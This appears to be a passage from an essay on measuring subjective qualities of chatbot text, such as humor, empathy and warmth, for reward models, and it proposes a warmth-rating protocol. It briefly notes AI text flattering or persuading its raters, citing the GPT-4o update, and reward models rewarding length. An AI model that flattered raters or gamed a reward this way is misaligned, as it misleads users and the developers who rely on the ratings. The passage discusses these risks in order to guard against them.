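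The two arguments concern different gaps in the data. Two yogurts with the same recorded data can taste different, whereas a sentence can be recorded in full. With enough ratings from the intended readers, a model could in principle predict their average response as well as the noise in the ratings allows. For text, the missing information is about the reader, such as who they are, what they were just talking about and what kind of day they have had.

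The beauty of a phrase can depend on its rhythm, and a pun can depend on pronunciation, but a text model has to infer both from spelling. *Who's Laughing Now?* (2025) reports that giving a model a spoken version of each joke improved its explanations slightly, by about 2.5 to 4 percent.

The evidence on humor is mixed. In *Cards Against LLMs* (2026), Fettach, Bied and colleagues had five 2025 models play a party game in which a player picks the funniest of ten cards to complete a sentence. The models picked the same card as the human player 13 to 18 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for random guessing and 19 percent for always picking the most popular card. They agreed with one another more often, in 21 to 45 percent of rounds. Part of that agreement had little to do with the joke, since a formula that used only each card's position and topic, not the sentence to be completed,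 predicted 36 percent of one model's choices.

Each round had only one human player, though, so Fettach and colleagues couldn't measure how often two people would pick the same card. If that figure is also about 18 percent, the best model predicts a stranger's sense of humor as well as another person does. *HumorRank* (2026) supports this more hopeful view, reporting that agreement between people and models tracked agreement between people when both jokes in a pair were funny. But models can also fail on easy cases. In *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (2025), which used a Japanese comedy game, models gave high scores to answers that were unrelated to the prompt and that people consistently found unfunny.

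Models do better when the question is closer to description. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had three experts, crowd workers and language models rate 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily and equals 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The median was 0.58 between experts and 0.60 between the experts and a model. Crowd workers agreed less with the experts.

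Agreement among experts was 0.77 on how much practical advice a reply gave, but only 0.29 on whether it communicated an understanding of the other person's feelings. Raters can see advice in the text, but to judge understanding they have to guess what two people were thinking and feeling. Even high agreement wouldn't show that the person with the problem felt understood, because none of the raters was that person. A language model therefore looks more useful as a member of a trained panel than as a substitute for the audience.

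### Where text differs from yogurt

Unlike yogurt, text can flatter or persuade the person rating it, as the GPT-4o update showed. To measure the effect of flattery, developers could take 200 answers, add a sentence praising the user to a copy of each, and have different users rate the two versions. If the praise raises the average rating by 0.6 points, the developers know roughly how large a penalty to apply to it. Persuasion is harder to measure because a good argument for a false conclusion can convince trained raters too. Someone has to check the conclusion without relying on the argument.

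That check matters because many answers are true or false regardless of what anyone thinks of them. Lambert and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning took its methods from control problems with a clear definition of success, such as minimizing a machine's energy use. Success is also clearly defined for some of what a chatbot writes, and a developer can set a strict limit on factual errors, as on rancidity in food. The count of wrongly spoken words served a similar purpose in the speech experiment. However, many claims take too much time or money to verify, so fact-checkers need a third answer, "couldn't check", that doesn't count as a pass.

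"Helpful" has no reference standard like the one sugar water provides for sweetness. Ghafouri and colleagues note that one annotator may take it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and another actionable. Duplicate items won't reveal these differences, because someone who always reads "helpful" as "comforting" will give very consistent scores.

The best substitute is a set of anchor examples. For audio tests with no original recording to compare with, ITU's *Method for the subjective quality assessment of audible differences of sound systems* (2019) acknowledges that listeners will judge against their own expectations, and advises including some systems of well-understood quality. For text, the anchors should include answers that separate the possible meanings of a word like "helpful", such as one that is informative but cold and one that is kind but empty. If raters disagree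 about which is more helpful, the developer should replace the word with several narrower attributes. Anchors are still a weaker reference than sugar water, since whoever writes them decides what the scale means.

An annotator who rates the same joke twice may remember it and repeat the earlier score, whereas a taster may not recognize last week's yogurt. Paraphrasing the joke the second time makes it harder to recognize, but the new wording may be better or worse. In a small survey by Ghafouri and colleagues, about 13 percent of annotators gave inconsistent scores to prompts that differed only slightly in wording. To check whether a change in score comes from the wording or from noise, a developer can show each version to a different group of new raters. If the groups' averages match, a difference between one person's two scores is more likely to be noise.

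The range of prompts is the biggest difficulty. A yogurt panel judges only yogurt, but a chatbot's raters may judge a poem, an answer to a tax question and a condolence letter in the same hour. A scorer trained on one kind of material may not work even on closely related material. *Comedic Fool's Gold* (2026) tested a humor scorer trained on ratings of cartoon captions and found that its rankings of conversational replies correlated negatively with predicted laughter. The predictions came from another model rather than a live audience, so it isn't certain which of the two was wrong. In the speech study, a combination of predictors trained on one collection of flawed speech was about 90 percent accurate on another, but accuracy was close to chance when the training and test collections were both clean.

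Developers can treat each kind of request as a separate product category with its own anchors and test. This multiplies the work, so it makes sense to start with a narrow category.

### A protocol for warmth

Suppose a company wants its customer-service model to write warmer replies to people whose orders arrived damaged. One of the empathy scales that Kumar and colleagues tested asks whether a reply expresses "warmth, compassion, concern, or similar feelings". Experts agreed poorly on two of that scale's three questions, including this one, and the study blames unclear definitions. The company therefore needs to define warmth by what a rater can point to in the text:

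*Warmth is how much the reply expresses concern for this customer, by acknowledging what went wrong and what it meant to them. Ignore the reply's length, whether it solves the problem, and any praise of the customer.*

Raters score practical help and praise in separate sessions. They score warmth from 0 to 10 against three anchors, all replies to a customer whose kettle, a birthday present, arrived broken.

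| Warmth | Anchor reply |
|---|---|
| 1 | Your refund request is approved. The money will reach your account by Friday. |
| 5 | We're sorry the kettle arrived broken. We've approved your refund, and the money will reach your account by Friday. |
| 9 | I'm so sorry the kettle arrived broken, especially as it was your mother's birthday present. That must have spoiled the surprise. I've approved your refund, and the money will reach your account by Friday. |

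All three replies offer the same refund, so raters can't mistake a better outcome for a warmer tone. But the warmer replies are longer, so the training set also needs long, cold replies that recite the refund policy and score 1.

Before paying for a panel, the company can have three or four employees rate the same replies several times. Pérez, Janowski and colleagues (2021) propose this as a quick pre-test for video in *Subjective Assessment Experiments That Recruit Few Observers With Repetitions (FOWR)*. The pre-test would show whether the scale is usable, but not what customers think.

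In the pilot, 12 trained raters score 60 new replies. Twenty of these serve as hidden anchors, for which the trainers have already agreed on the correct level. A week later, the raters rescore ten of the replies unchanged and ten others in paraphrase. A rater fails if they score more than three of the anchors more than 2 points away from the agreed level, or if the typical gap between their two scores for an unchanged reply exceeds 1.4 points, the limit for olive oil tasters. The company can also have a language model score the replies, and use it as an extra rater if it matches the panel's average as well as the median panelist does.

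The company runs a separate study to find out whether customers like warmth. It randomly sends real customers a plain, moderately warm or very warm reply with the same refund, then asks them to rate how much they liked the reply on a nine-point scale, once that day and again a week later. Three levels are necessary because liking may peak at moderate warmth. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, about 250 customers per version give an 80 percent chance of detecting a half-point difference between two versions.

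Before collecting any data, the company should write down what would make it stop the project. These limits are judgments, and another company might set them differently.

| Stage | Stop if | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Krippendorff's alpha is still below 0.25 after retraining | The averages of two 12-person panels would correlate at less than 0.8 |
| Pilot | More than a quarter of the raters fail | The definition is probably at fault, not the raters |
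| Pilot | Long, cold replies average over 1 point more than short, cold ones | Raters are rewarding length |
| Customer study | Neither warmer version gains at least 0.15 points in liking | A true gain of half a point is then unlikely |
| Reward model | On new kinds of complaint, it beats "pick the longer reply" by less than 10 percentage points over 400 pairs | It may have learned little beyond length |
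| Optimization | A fact-checker finds any false promise in 300 replies | Customers will rely on what the reply says |

The fact-checker compares each promise with the order records and the refund policy, and doesn't see the warmth scores. If the fact-checker finds no false promises in 300 replies, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 percent. At that rate, a company that sends 10,000 replies a week could be promising as many as 100 customers something they won't get.
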